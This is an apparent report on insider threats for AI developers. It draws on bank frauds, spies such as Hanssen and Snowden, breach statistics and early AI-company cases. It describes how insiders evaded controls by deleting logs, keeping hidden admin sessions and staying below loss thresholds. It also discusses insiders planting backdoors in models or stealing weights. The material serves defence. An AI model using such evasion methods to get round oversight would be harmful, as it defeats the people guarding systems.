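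Before Tipton, there was a similar case in Nevada. In the early 1990s Ronald Harris was a programmer for the state's gambling regulator, and his job was to find flaws in slot machine software. He secretly altered some machines to pay out when a player inserted coins in a particular sequence. He was caught after an accomplice tried to collect a suspiciously large keno prize. Both men were responsible for the security of the machines they corrupted, and both were caught when someone had to claim the money in person, whereas an insider who plants a backdoor in an AI model may never need to do so.

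### Thefts from outside

In February 2016, hackers used the Bangladesh central bank's own terminal to send 35 payment orders, totalling $951 million, to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where the central bank kept an account. US prosecutors have linked the hackers to North Korea. The hackers had got in about a year earlier through emails from a supposed job applicant. The New York bank carried out five of the orders, worth $101 million, before it stopped the rest. A misspelt word in one order led to the recovery of $20 million, but $81 million reached the Philippines, where most of it disappeared through casinos.

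The hackers had also disabled the printer that recorded each transfer on paper, and they had timed the theft for a weekend. Staff in Dhaka discovered the theft within days, once they got the printer working again.

The theft from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, was much larger. Bybit required several people to approve any transfer from its main store of funds. In February 2025 hackers broke into the computer of a developer at Safe, the company that supplied the approval software, and changed the web page on which the approvers reviewed transfers. The malicious code activated only for Bybit's wallet. The approvers, including the chief executive, saw a routine transfer and signed, giving the hackers control of about $1.5 billion. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

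Nobody at Bybit was dishonest, and the signatories followed its rule requiring several signatures. The rule failed because they all relied on the same screen. A second approver adds little protection if both approvers get their information from a source that one attacker can change, whether that attacker is an outsider or an employee.

Both companies noticed the loss quickly because money was missing. Outsiders who want information can stay hidden for longer, particularly if they recruit an insider. In May 2025 Coinbase, the largest American cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed that criminals had bribed customer support contractors outside the United States to copy the records of about 69,500 customers, including addresses and images of identity documents. The criminals used the records to impersonate Coinbase and trick customers into handing over their funds, then demanded $20 million from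 the company. Coinbase refused and offered the same amount as a reward for information. It estimated the total cost at $180 million to $400 million.

The copying had started in December 2024, more than four months before the ransom demand. During that time, Coinbase caught some of the contractors through its monitoring and dismissed them, but it did not recognise that they were part of one organised campaign until the criminals made contact.

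Similar schemes had happened before on a smaller scale. In one case that Cummings and colleagues describe, an identity thief offered a branch manager $1,000 for each customer account. The manager refused until his father, who had met the thief in prison, persuaded him. He passed on the details of 25 customers, and the gang stole $228,000. Of the 13 insiders in the study known to have had accomplices, 12 worked with someone outside the firm. Better pay or vetting for support staff would have addressed the risk of staff accepting such a deal, and tighter limits on how many records each person could open would have reduced what outsiders could buy.

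### The controls that banks settled on

Segregation of duties is the oldest of the standard controls, and the Barings inquiry called it fundamental to any effective control system. It works by forcing a dishonest employee to find an accomplice. The CERT cases offer some evidence that this is difficult, since only four of the 67 insiders are known to have colluded with a colleague, although it is unclear from the files whether 14 others did. But managers often did not need a willing accomplice because they could get subordinates to help unknowingly, much as Tina Peters did in Mesa County.

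Reconciliation means comparing two records of the same transactions and explaining every difference. Its value depends on who keeps the second record. Leeson's back office could make its own books agree, but it could not change what the exchanges in Singapore and Osaka had recorded. If London had compared the money it was sending with the exchanges' figures for each client, the secret positions would have shown up as a gap. Kerviel avoided reconciliation by cancelling his trades before any second record existed, and the Bangladesh hackers attacked the printer for a similar reason. Auditors found a high share of the frauds in the CERT study, which is indirect evidence that this kind of checking works, though it cannot show how many frauds they missed.

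Compulsory leave requires staff in sensitive posts to stay away from work for a fixed period while someone else does their job. Many frauds need constant attention. Kerviel, for example, had to keep replacing his fictitious trades, and a substitute would have had to deal with the ones that fell due. Toshihide Iguchi, a bond trader at Daiwa Bank in New York, hid $1.1 billion in losses for 11 years until he confessed in 1995. The following year the US Federal Reserve advised banks to keep people in sensitive positions away for at least two consecutive weeks a year.

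The evidence for compulsory leave is weaker than its popularity might suggest. Surveys by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners have found that median fraud losses are much smaller, often by around half, at organisations that rotate jobs or enforce leave. Those organisations probably have better controls in general, so leave may explain only part of the difference. Cummings and colleagues include compulsory leave in their model of how fraud comes to light, but present the model as a set of hypotheses for others to test.

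Leave would also have done nothing about Tipton, because his code needed no maintenance once it was in the machine. The same is true of an employee who copies a model's weights once or plants a backdoor and moves on to other work. Leave would help an AI developer more against an insider who has to keep intervening, for example by editing the results of each new evaluation.

### What has to balance when a company trains a model?

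Accountants record every transaction twice, as money leaving one account and entering another, and the two totals must match. Dishonest staff can falsify both entries, but the stolen money is still missing from somewhere, and whoever lost it tends to complain. Customers detected 30 per cent of the frauds in the CERT study.

Neither theft of weights nor a backdoor leaves that kind of gap. The developer keeps its own copy after a theft, and a backdoor does not harm customers until someone uses the trigger.

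A developer can still reconcile what goes into a model. It could compare three pairs of records:

- **Data:** the list of approved training examples, and the log of examples that the training software actually read.
- **Code:** the version that reviewers approved, and the version running on the cluster. This is the comparison that would have caught Tipton.
- **Computing time:** the chip-hours that managers approved, and the chip-hours that the cluster recorded. An unapproved training run would appear as a surplus, although a short one could easily get lost in the normal variation.

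Suppose a team approves 200,000 examples for post-training and an employee secretly adds 300. The log will list 200,300 examples, so a count reveals the addition. If the employee replaces 300 approved examples instead, the count still matches, but comparing hashes of the individual examples reveals the replacement. Either check works only if a different team keeps the log.

Now suppose the employee's job is to write training examples, and the 300 harmful ones are in the set that the team approved, so all the records match. Banks have the same problem when a manager signs a false invoice. The payment matches the paperwork, and the bank discovers the fraud only if someone checks whether the supplier exists. The equivalent check for a developer is to have a second person read the examples before approving them, but that person could easily miss a few hundred harmless-looking ones among 200,000.

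## What have insiders in intelligence agencies done?

Banks usually discover fraud because money is missing, but an intelligence agency, like an AI developer, still has the original after someone steals a copy. Intelligence agencies screen their staff far more closely than banks or election offices do, yet Robert Hanssen, Ana Montes, Edward Snowden and Joshua Schulte all held high security clearances when they disclosed American secrets.

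### Robert Hanssen

Robert Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and spent most of his career working against Soviet spies. He first sold secrets to Soviet military intelligence in 1979, and he spied in three periods (1979–81, 1985–91 and 1999–2001). The FBI arrested him two months before he had to retire. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), he handed over thousands of pages of classified documents, including some on American strategy for nuclear war. He also identified dozens of human sources, at least three of whom were later executed. Moscow paid him more than half a million dollars in cash, plus three diamonds.

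In his last period of spying, Hanssen took most of his material from the FBI's own case-management system, where he ran thousands of searches unrelated to his job. He looked up his own name, his address and the places where he left packages for the Russians, to check whether anyone suspected him. He even found the investigation meant to identify him, and saw that investigators were pursuing someone else. The FBI could audit users' searches, but did so only after an allegation of wrongdoing.

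Several incidents could have prompted an allegation against Hanssen. In 1990 his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor about unexplained cash in Hanssen's house, and the supervisor dismissed it. Hanssen later broke into his colleagues' computers and escaped punishment by presenting the break-in as a demonstration of poor security. When technicians found password-cracking software on his machine, he said he had needed it to connect a colour printer. Nobody recorded these incidents in his personnel or security file.

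The FBI spent years investigating an innocent CIA officer, Brian Kelley, without opening even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees. It identified Hanssen in late 2000, when a former Russian intelligence officer sold it material from the KGB's file, reportedly for $7 million. The inspectors concluded that Hanssen had often been reckless and lasted so long because the FBI's internal security relied on trust. Six years after his arrest, auditors found some of the fixes still incomplete, according to Route Fifty's *Auditors give FBI tech fixes mixed marks* (2007).

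### Ana Montes

Montes was the leading Cuba analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, and she worked for Cuba throughout her 16 years there. The Defense Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005) describes how she avoided leaving evidence. Guards searched bags at random, so she never took a classified document out of the building. Instead, she memorised what she read and wrote notes from memory. She also searched the classified systems only for subjects that her job covered, so the kind of audit that would have exposed Hanssen would have found nothing unusual. A researcher could take a training method out of an AI company in the same way.

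An analyst can also harm an agency by changing what it believes. Montes briefed senior officials and contributed to a 1998 Pentagon assessment that Cuba posed little military threat to the United States. After her arrest, critics suspected that she had slanted it. The evidence is thin, since other agencies had helped to write the assessment and its conclusion was quite possibly correct. Montes said she had tried not to write anything that the available intelligence could not support. She could still have chosen which intelligence to emphasise, and a reviewer who checked each statement against its source would have found no error. An evaluation researcher at an AI developer could mislead executives in much the same way, by leaving out the tests that a model would fail.

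In 1996 a colleague reported Montes after Cuba shot down two of an exile group's planes. Montes had arranged a meeting for the day before the attack, and the meeting seemed to help Cuba's case. She had also left the Pentagon early during the crisis. A DIA investigator interviewed her and others, found that their accounts matched, and could not confirm the suspicion.

By 1998 investigators knew that Cuba had an agent somewhere in the US government, but they thought the agent probably worked for the CIA. A clue about travel to the naval base at Guantánamo eventually helped lead them to Montes. One counterintelligence official told the inspectors that "the only reason we caught her is because we got lucky". The FBI arrested her ten days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, sooner than it wanted, because she was about to join work on the war in Afghanistan. Among much else, she had given Cuba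 the names of four undercover American officers. She was sentenced to 25 years in prison.

### Edward Snowden

Snowden was a contractor who maintained computers in Hawaii for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. He began copying files in bulk in July 2012, two weeks after a reprimand for an angry email. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures of Former National Security Agency Contractor Edward Snowden* (2016) estimates that he took about 1.5 million documents.

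None of Snowden's methods required advanced skills. He used standard programs for downloading many web pages at once, and wrote simple scripts to direct them. He used his administrator's privileges to search colleagues' personal drives, and asked several colleagues for their login details to reach files he could not open himself. Moving large numbers of files was part of his job, so the traffic set off no alarms. A fellow administrator noticed how much storage he was using, but accepted his explanation that it was for work. In 2013 Snowden took a new job with access to more documents. He could not copy files out from his new computer, so he drove back to his old desk after hours to do it.

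The NSA discovered the copying only in June 2013, when newspapers began publishing the documents and Snowden was already in Hong Kong. The committee judged that fairly simple measures, such as disabling removable drives and requiring a second person for transfers to them, would have greatly reduced or stopped the theft. Three years later, defence inspectors found that the NSA had still not effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access.

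The committee's account is hostile to Snowden. Barton Gellman, a journalist who had received documents from him, called it one-sided in a critique for The Century Foundation. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the telephone-records programme Snowden had exposed was unlawful, and many people regard him as a whistleblower. The dispute over whether he should have taken the files has little bearing on how he took them.

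### Joshua Schulte

Schulte wrote hacking tools for the CIA. He fell out with a colleague and then with his managers, who took away some of his administrator rights in April 2016. Prosecutors later showed that he kept a secret administrator session open. On 20 April he used it to restore his privileges and copy the unit's archive of tools from a backup. He then returned the system to its earlier state and deleted the logs. The Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *Ex-CIA hacker who leaked secrets to WikiLeaks sentenced to 40 years* quotes the US attorney's view that he wanted revenge for how the CIA had handled his earlier security breaches.

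The CIA learned of the theft almost 11 months later, when WikiLeaks published some of the files. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) called the theft the largest data loss in the agency's history. Staff had shared administrator passwords, and the unit had no effective controls on removable drives, according to passages quoted by the journalist Raphael Satter. The task force could only estimate the loss as between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, according to Roll Call (2020). It wrote that "we might still be unaware of the loss" if Schulte had given the files to a foreign state instead of WikiLeaks.

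A first jury failed to agree on the main charges, but a second convicted Schulte in 2022. Fortune (2024) reported that he received a 40-year sentence, which also covered possession of child sexual abuse images. His managers had recognised that it was dangerous to let an angry administrator keep his privileges. They removed some of his privileges but missed the session that let him restore them.

### Two break-ins

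Outsiders have stolen from the US government on a similar scale. In May 2014 hackers used the stolen password of a contractor's employee to log in to the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages records on federal employees. Later that month OPM expelled a different group of intruders without realising that these hackers were also inside. In April 2015 a security engineer noticed traffic going to a suspicious web address. By then the hackers had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people and fingerprints from 5.6 million. American officials blamed China.

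Russia's foreign intelligence service instead tampered with software from SolarWinds, a Texas company whose programs many organisations use to manage their networks. It broke into the company and planted malicious code on the computers that assembled its product. When assembly started, the code replaced one file with a corrupted version, then restored the original afterwards. SolarWinds' programmers therefore saw only clean code, and the company itself signed and sent out the corrupted update. Eddie Tipton had made a similar substitution in the lottery machines, but he was an insider.

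About 18,000 customers installed the SolarWinds update. The Russians then broke into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. In late 2020 the security company FireEye noticed that someone had registered a second phone to an employee's account, and traced the intrusion to SolarWinds.

| Case | Time before discovery | Scale | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanssen | 21 years, with gaps | Thousands of pages, dozens of sources | Purchased Russian file |
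| Montes | 16 years | Names of four undercover officers, much of what the US knew about Cuba | Intelligence about a Cuban agent |
| Snowden | 11 months | About 1.5 million documents | Newspapers published them |
| Schulte | 11 months | Up to 34 terabytes | WikiLeaks published them |
| OPM | 11 months | Records on 21.5 million people | Suspicious network traffic |
| SolarWinds | 15 months | 18,000 customers exposed, about 100 companies and nine agencies broken into | Unfamiliar phone on an account |

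The two break-ins took about as long to discover as the thefts by Snowden and Schulte. Defenders found the break-ins on their own, but discovered the thefts only after the stolen material appeared in public. Hanssen and Montes published nothing and went undetected for far longer. Snowden and Schulte also took material that was harder to reach from outside, because they copied it from classified networks separate from the public internet, while OPM's files were on ordinary government systems.

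### How foreign services recruit

Recruiters typically look for someone with useful access, find out what that person wants or fears, and begin with a harmless request. In 1984 Montes was working at the Justice Department and had been studying at Johns Hopkins, where she often criticised American policy in Nicaragua. A fellow student who was secretly helping Cuba asked if she would translate some news articles for friends. The translations were actually for a Cuban intelligence officer, and Montes agreed over dinner to help. A few months later she travelled secretly to Cuba, and that autumn she started at the DIA. She said she would have refused payment.

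Other services have used coercion. In the 1950s the KGB photographed John Vassall, a clerk at the British embassy in Moscow, having sex with men, which was then a crime in Britain. It blackmailed him into spying until 1962. Czechoslovakia planted an officer, Karl Koecher, who emigrated to the United States, passed the CIA's screening and became a translator there in 1973. The internet has made it easier to find potential recruits. Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean who worked for Chinese intelligence, posted a fake consulting job in 2018 and received more than 400 CVs, most of them from American military and government staff with security clearances.

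Many spies volunteer. Hanssen approached the Soviets himself, and Katherine Herbig's long-running research for the Defense Department found that more American spies had volunteered than had been recruited. Volunteers still need a buyer, so a foreign intelligence service provides the money and instructions whether a spy volunteers or is recruited.

The OPM theft shows how outsiders can steal information that would help them recruit insiders. Applicants for a security clearance have to list their debts, drug use, foreign relatives and psychological treatment, which is roughly what a recruiter would want to know. The CIA reportedly withdrew some officers from Beijing as a precaution after the theft. OPM's spending on network security therefore also went toward protecting every agency whose staff were in its files from recruited insiders.

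### Bunn and Sagan's lessons

Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, and Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, collected cases from nuclear sites and other heavily guarded places. They published ten lessons in 2014, each phrased as a mistake to avoid, and expanded the work into the 2016 book *Insider Threats*.

One mistake is to believe that serious insider problems happen only in other organisations. In 1984, after the Indian army stormed the Sikhs' holiest temple, officials wanted to remove Sikhs from Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's bodyguard. She refused, partly because she did not want to treat loyal men as suspects over their religion. Her staff settled for never posting two Sikh guards together. One guard got around this by claiming a stomach complaint and asking for a post near a lavatory, and he and a second Sikh guard shot her dead. The FBI made the same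 mistake when it searched only the CIA for the spy who turned out to be Hanssen, one of its own agents.

Several of the lessons concern signs and rules that people ignore. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at a US Army laboratory, mailed the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before any trial, and some scientists doubt the finding. He had written to a colleague about his paranoid thoughts in 2000, and he kept his access. At Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, guards did well in a mock attack in 2003 because they had seen the plans beforehand.

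Bunn and Sagan also warn that insiders learn how the controls work. Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at a Russian nuclear plant, stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992. He knew that the plant's accountants treated losses of up to 3 per cent as normal, so he took amounts small enough to stay below that limit. A cap on the data leaving a company's servers would have the same weakness if it let a thief copy the weights in small pieces over several months.

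The remaining lessons are that organizations should not rely on background checks or any other single measure, rule out conspiracies, neglect disgruntled staff, worry only about malicious insiders, or concentrate on prevention at the expense of limiting the damage. All ten lessons come from disasters, where the warning signs are obvious in hindsight. The cases cannot show how many harmless employees send a worrying email or complain about their managers, so they are a poor guide to how much suspicion is too much.

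### James Angleton's mole hunt

James Angleton ran the CIA's counterintelligence staff from 1954. His friend Kim Philby, a senior British intelligence officer, turned out to be a Soviet spy. Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB officer who defected in 1961, told Angleton that the Soviets had a mole inside the CIA. Golitsyn also said that Moscow would send false defectors to discredit him, so anyone who contradicted him seemed to confirm his claims.

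The CIA investigated dozens of its own officers, some for little more than a Slavic background or a surname beginning with K. It pushed out Peter Karlow, who was innocent, and stalled the careers of others. It also locked up Yuri Nosenko, a later defector, for more than three years before accepting that he was genuine. Operations against the Soviet Union slowed badly because officers distrusted their own sources. The hunt never caught a mole on the CIA's staff. The agency's director forced Angleton out in 1974, and in 1980 Congress allowed the CIA to compensate Karlow and other victims.

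Angleton's hunt also made the next real mole harder to catch. CIA officers came to regard counterintelligence as paranoid and damaging to careers, and later inquiries partly blamed that attitude for how slowly the agency came to suspect Aldrich Ames, who sold secrets to Moscow from 1985 to 1994. Besides the immediate harm, accusing innocent staff therefore makes an organisation's managers reluctant to act on good evidence later.

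### What did vetting achieve?

Montes was the only one of the four who was already a spy when she joined the agency she betrayed. The DIA's background investigation found problems, including false statements in her application, but officials could not agree whether the security office or the personnel office should handle them, and she kept her clearance. Hanssen started spying three years after the FBI hired him, and Schulte's grievance grew out of his job, so pre-employment screening could not have found plans that they had not yet made.

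Repeated checks should do better, but those on Hanssen and Snowden were superficial. The FBI reinvestigated Hanssen once in 25 years, mostly by interviewing people he had suggested. When Snowden was reinvestigated in 2011, investigators did not contact his former managers at the CIA, who had repeatedly reprimanded him, and obtained no character references except from his mother and his girlfriend. The CIA put a warning about him in a shared database, but it appeared only after the NSA had looked him up.

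The polygraph, which records signs of stress such as sweating and heart rate during questioning, did not stop them either. Montes passed, Snowden passed on his second attempt, and the FBI never tested Hanssen. Defenders of the test point to the people it deters or screens out, who do not appear in a list of known spies. The Defense Department inspectors cite four spies who avoided jobs that required a polygraph, and CIA doctors who said the test identified 50 to 75 per cent of the most troubled applicants. That is some evidence that the test helps with hiring, although people with drug problems or debts are presumably easier to find than trained agents.

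Polygraph screening for spies is difficult mainly because spies are rare. In 2003 a committee of the US National Research Council worked through an example with 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a polygraph more accurate than the committee thought likely in practice. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the spies, it would also flag 1,598 innocent people. If they set it to flag only 39 innocent people, it would catch just two spies.

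US law bars most private companies from screening staff by polygraph, but the same arithmetic applies to any test of character, including those now proposed for AI staff. At a developer with 2,000 employees, two of them spies, a test as accurate as the committee's would flag about 320 people at the stricter setting. Those flagged would probably include at least one spy, but the company would still have to distinguish any spies from the innocent employees.

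## How often are insiders to blame?

Hanssen and Kerviel are famous because they did so much damage, so their cases show what an insider can do but not how often it happens. Breach statistics are a better guide to frequency, but most of them count stolen customer records, and their estimates of the share caused by insiders vary widely.

### Recorded breaches

The best-known annual count is the *Data Breach Investigations Report*, which the American telecoms company Verizon compiles from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and insurers. The 2026 edition covers 22,625 confirmed breaches, nearly all from the year to October 2025. Verizon attributes 88 per cent of them to outsiders and 12 per cent to insiders.

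The internal figure includes mistakes. Verizon attributed 1,750 breaches to errors, such as sending a file to the wrong person or leaving a database open to the internet. It attributed 766 to misuse, where someone knowingly used their access in a way the employer had not allowed. About 70 per cent of the internal breaches were accidents.

Most of the misuse wasn't malicious either. The motive in 60 per cent of cases was convenience, such as when an employee emails company files to a personal account to work from home. Money was a motive in 33 per cent, and spying and grudges in 4 per cent each. If those proportions hold for all 766 cases, about 300 breaches involved an insider who was out for gain or meant harm. That is between 1 and 2 per cent of all breaches, or roughly one for every 65 by outsiders. The estimate is rough because Verizon often has few details about the culprits. It knew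 the person's job in only 89 of the misuse cases.

The internal share varies a lot between sectors:

| Sector | Breaches | External | Internal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and insurance | 1,300 | 88% | 12% |
| Government | 2,410 | 56% | 44% |
| Information (software, telecoms, media) | 1,099 | 89% | 11% |
| Professional services (including IT and research firms) | 2,558 | 97% | 3% |

Government's high internal share is partly due to errors, which account for 31 per cent of its breaches. Of those errors, 88 per cent were letters, emails or forms sent to the wrong recipient. Government bodies also have to report more kinds of incident than most companies do. In finance, the internal share fell from 22 per cent to 12 per cent in a single year, probably more because of who supplied the data than because bankers changed their behaviour. An AI developer could fit either of the last two rows, but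 neither represents a company whose main asset is a single very large file.

Verizon defines a breach as a confirmed disclosure of data to someone unauthorised. These percentages would therefore exclude an employee who secretly altered a model's training data, unless data was also disclosed, so they are evidence about theft but not tampering.

### Why some surveys give much higher figures

The Ponemon Institute, an American research firm, interviewed staff at 354 organisations for its *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026) and counted 7,490 insider incidents. The average organisation had 13.8 incidents a year from negligence, 6.3 from malicious insiders and 5.3 from stolen credentials.

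The survey included only organisations that had already had at least one serious insider incident, so it cannot show how common such incidents are elsewhere. It also counts an outsider who logs in with a stolen password as an insider. Verizon found credential abuse at some stage in 39 per cent of the breaches that did not involve error or misuse. Under the survey's definition, those breaches would count as internal, raising Verizon's internal share from 12 per cent to about 47 per cent.

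DTEX, which sells software for managing insider risk, paid for the survey behind Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks Global Report* (2026). Its page for the report advertises that companies with an insider-risk programme avoid seven incidents and save $8.2 million. DTEX benefits from a broad definition of insider risk and a large total, though that doesn't make the survey answers false.

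The two sources are closer on the mix of internal incidents. Excluding stolen credentials, about a third of Ponemon's incidents were malicious, and misuse made up 30 per cent of Verizon's internal breaches. However, Ponemon would presumably class many of Verizon's convenience cases as negligence, and removing those cases lowers the misuse share to about 12 per cent.

BetaNews' *Insider breaches hit 61 percent of enterprises* reports another Ponemon survey, which the security company OPSWAT sponsored. In the survey, 61 per cent of *organisations* had a file-related breach caused by a negligent or malicious insider in the past two years. This figure is easy to misread as the share of breaches that insiders caused. If each organisation had 25 breaches in two years and insiders caused 4 per cent of them, the chance that an organisation had at least one insider breach would be 1 − 0.96²⁵, or 64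 per cent. The 61 per cent figure is therefore compatible with insiders causing one breach in 25.

Gurucul's *2026 Insider Risk Report* (2026), an opinion survey from another security vendor, covered 725 IT and security professionals. Negligent insiders were a top concern for 74 per cent of them and malicious insiders for 59 per cent. These answers are weak evidence of how often insiders are to blame, because people can reasonably worry about something rare if it would be very damaging.

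### What the counts miss

Undetected breaches probably make the insider share look too low. A ransomware gang has to announce itself to get paid, and ransomware featured in 48 per cent of Verizon's breaches. An employee who copies files they are allowed to open has no reason to tell anyone. Verizon says that simply reviewing what people did before they resigned caught numerous breaches in its data, which suggests that employers who skip this review miss some. But foreign intelligence services that break in also try to stay hidden, so for espionage it isn't clear whether the undetected cases are mostly insiders or outsiders.

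Quiet settlements also lower the recorded share of insider incidents. An employer can dismiss someone without publicity, and breach notification laws mostly cover personal data, so a company that loses a trade secret often has no duty to tell the public. An intrusion that exposes customers' records is harder to keep private.

A change in how Verizon gathers cases has also lowered the internal share. Internal breaches made up 18 per cent of the about 12,000 breaches in the 2025 edition. Verizon then expanded its bulk collection of cases from ransomware, extortion and espionage campaigns, and the total almost doubled. The internal share fell to 12 per cent, but that works out to about 2,700 recorded internal breaches, up from about 2,200.

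Stolen credentials can distort the count in either direction, even when everyone agrees on what counts as an insider incident. The insider share comes out too high when investigators blame an employee for something a hacker did, and too low when they believe a dishonest employee who claims to have been hacked. Nobody seems to know which mistake is more common.

Planted employees are easy to miss because many never cause a recorded breach. North Korea has placed IT workers in foreign companies under stolen identities, mainly to collect their salaries. Verizon estimates that they used about 15,000 identities, or three to five per worker, which implies a few thousand workers. Some employers found that the impostors were among their best new recruits. Amazon reported blocking more than 1,800 attempts by such workers to get hired. These workers are insiders once hired, and leaving them out of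 the count makes recruited insiders look rarer than they are.

By contrast, someone who judged the risk from famous cases, or from collections of convictions such as the CERT fraud study, would overestimate how often insiders turn against their employers and how much damage a typical malicious insider does.

Correcting for all this would probably raise the share of breaches caused by malicious insiders above 1 to 2 per cent, though it is hard to say by how much. If investigators missed four malicious insiders for every one they recorded, and missed no outsiders, the share would still be only about 6 per cent.

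### Loss per incident

A rare type of breach can still deserve a lot of attention if each one is very costly. The usual source on cost is IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, based on Ponemon's study of 600 breached organisations. IBM sponsored the study and sells security software.

| Cause of the breach | Average cost | Days to find and contain |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious insider | $4.92 million | 260 |
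| Compromised supplier | $4.91 million | 267 |
| Phishing | $4.80 million | 254 |
| Stolen credentials | $4.67 million | 246 |
| Unpatched software flaw | $4.24 million | 245 |
| Insider error | $3.62 million | 213 |
| All breaches | $4.44 million | 241 |

Breaches by malicious insiders cost the most on average, but only $10,000 more than breaches through compromised suppliers and 11 per cent more than the overall average. The gap with the overall average changes between editions. IBM's *What are insider threats?* quotes the 2024 edition's figure of $4.99 million for malicious insiders, which was about 2 per cent above that year's overall average of $4.88 million.

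By 2026 the overall average cost of a breach had risen to $4.99 million, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports that the most expensive breaches in IBM's 2026 edition involved outsiders impersonating someone. Phishing by phone call or text message cost $5.29 million on average, and tricks such as posing as the help desk cost $5.23 million.

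Ponemon Institute got a different order in its insider survey. A malicious insider cost $742,125 per incident and a credential thief $842,462, so the outsider did more damage. The amounts are much smaller than IBM's, probably because the survey counts many minor incidents. (It also gives $4.7 million as the cost "per" malicious incident, but that is 6.3 incidents at $742,125 each, an organisation's total for the year.)

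IBM also repeats an older Verizon comparison, in which external breaches exposed about 200 million records on average and breaches involving insiders exposed a billion or more. Averages that large must come from a few enormous leaks. The number of records is also a poor guide to harm, because even a small leak can do serious damage, as when Ana Montes gave Cuba the names of four people.

On this evidence, an ordinary malicious insider costs a company about as much as an ordinary hacker. Outsiders cause about 65 times as many recorded breaches, so each malicious insider would have to do about 65 times as much damage as each outsider for the two groups to cause equal total losses. That is far larger than any difference in these surveys.

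But the surveys hardly cover the breaches that would matter most to an AI developer. The breaches in IBM's 2025 study exposed between 2,960 and 113,620 records, and the study counts costs such as investigations, notification letters and lost customers. It has no category for the loss of an asset that a thief can use indefinitely. Kerviel, an insider, cost his bank €4.9 billion, and the outsiders who robbed Bybit took about $1.5 billion, so either group can cause a loss hundreds of times the average. A developer would need to know who is behind the few breaches that reach its weights, and the published statistics don't show that.

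### How risk grows with headcount

A developer can at least work out how the risk from insiders depends on the number of people with access. Suppose *n* people can copy a model's weights, and each independently has a probability *p* of turning against the company in a given year. The chance that all of them stay honest that year is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one turns is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

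| Yearly chance that a given person turns | 20 people | 200 people | 2,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 1 in 100 | 18% | 87% | almost 100% |

Nobody has measured *p* for AI researchers, so 1 in 1,000 is only an assumption. For a rough comparison, Ponemon's figure of 6.3 malicious incidents a year per company works out to about 1 in 1,000 employees at a company of 6,300, if a different person caused each incident. That rate is too high for a typical employer, because the companies Ponemon studied all had a history of insider incidents. Many of the culprits were also presumably after something much less valuable than a model's weights.

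While the risk of having at least one bad insider is small, it grows almost in proportion to headcount. At an annual rate of 1 in 1,000 people, cutting access from 200 people to 20 reduces the risk over a year from 18 per cent to 2 per cent. In a large group, a modest cut has less effect on this risk. Going from 2,000 people to 1,000 lowers it only from 86 per cent to 63 per cent, although it halves the expected number of bad insiders from two to one. The risk grows with time in the same way as with headcount, so a group of 200 has a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one bad insider over five years.

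The assumption that insiders turn malicious independently of one another is often wrong. A round of layoffs or a bitter dispute over company policy can give many employees a grievance at once, and a recruiter who has bribed one contractor may ask for introductions to others.

Suppose 200 people have the same average risk of 1 in 1,000, but all of it falls in one year out of ten, when the risk is 1 in 100. The chance of at least one bad insider in a randomly chosen year drops from 18 per cent to about 9 per cent, but the chance of two or more in the same year rises from under 2 per cent to 6 per cent. This clustering weakens any safeguard that relies on a second employee being honest.

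The formula also assumes that everyone has the same *p*. Verizon reports that a small group of employees usually commits a large share of policy violations. It also cites data from almost 270,000 work computers, which showed that about 1 in 500 employees had opened material that could expose them to blackmail, such as extremist content. If the average risk stays the same, uneven risk barely changes the chance that somebody turns, but it means that whose access is removed can matter more than how many people lose it.

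If a determined recruiter is targeting insiders, *p* may depend on *n*. When only 20 people can reach the weights, a foreign service that wants them will concentrate on those 20, and each will face more pressure than they would as one of 2,000. Cutting access would still help, but by less than the table shows.

The same arithmetic applies to outsiders who steal passwords, because each account gives them another way in. In a typical organisation in Verizon's data, 4 per cent of the accounts on its Windows network used a password that had already leaked. At that rate, a group of 20 accounts has a 56 per cent chance of including at least one with a leaked password, and a group of 200 is almost certain to include one. A second login check, such as a code from a phone, would stop many attempts to use those passwords.

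## What has happened at AI companies so far?

General breach statistics mostly concern customer records, but AI companies now have a short history of security incidents. The best-documented are five cases involving insiders and two involving outsiders. Only one has led to a court verdict, so much of the available detail comes from allegations or companies' accounts of their own failures.

### Trade secrets at Google

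Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. In May 2022 he began uploading confidential documents to his personal cloud account, and over the next year he took more than two thousand pages, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's January 2026 press release, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. The documents described Google's custom AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. They would help someone build a data centre for training models, but they did not include a model's weights.

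According to the 2024 indictment, Ding pasted text from Google's files into the notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Around June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. By early 2023 he was setting up his own company in China and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

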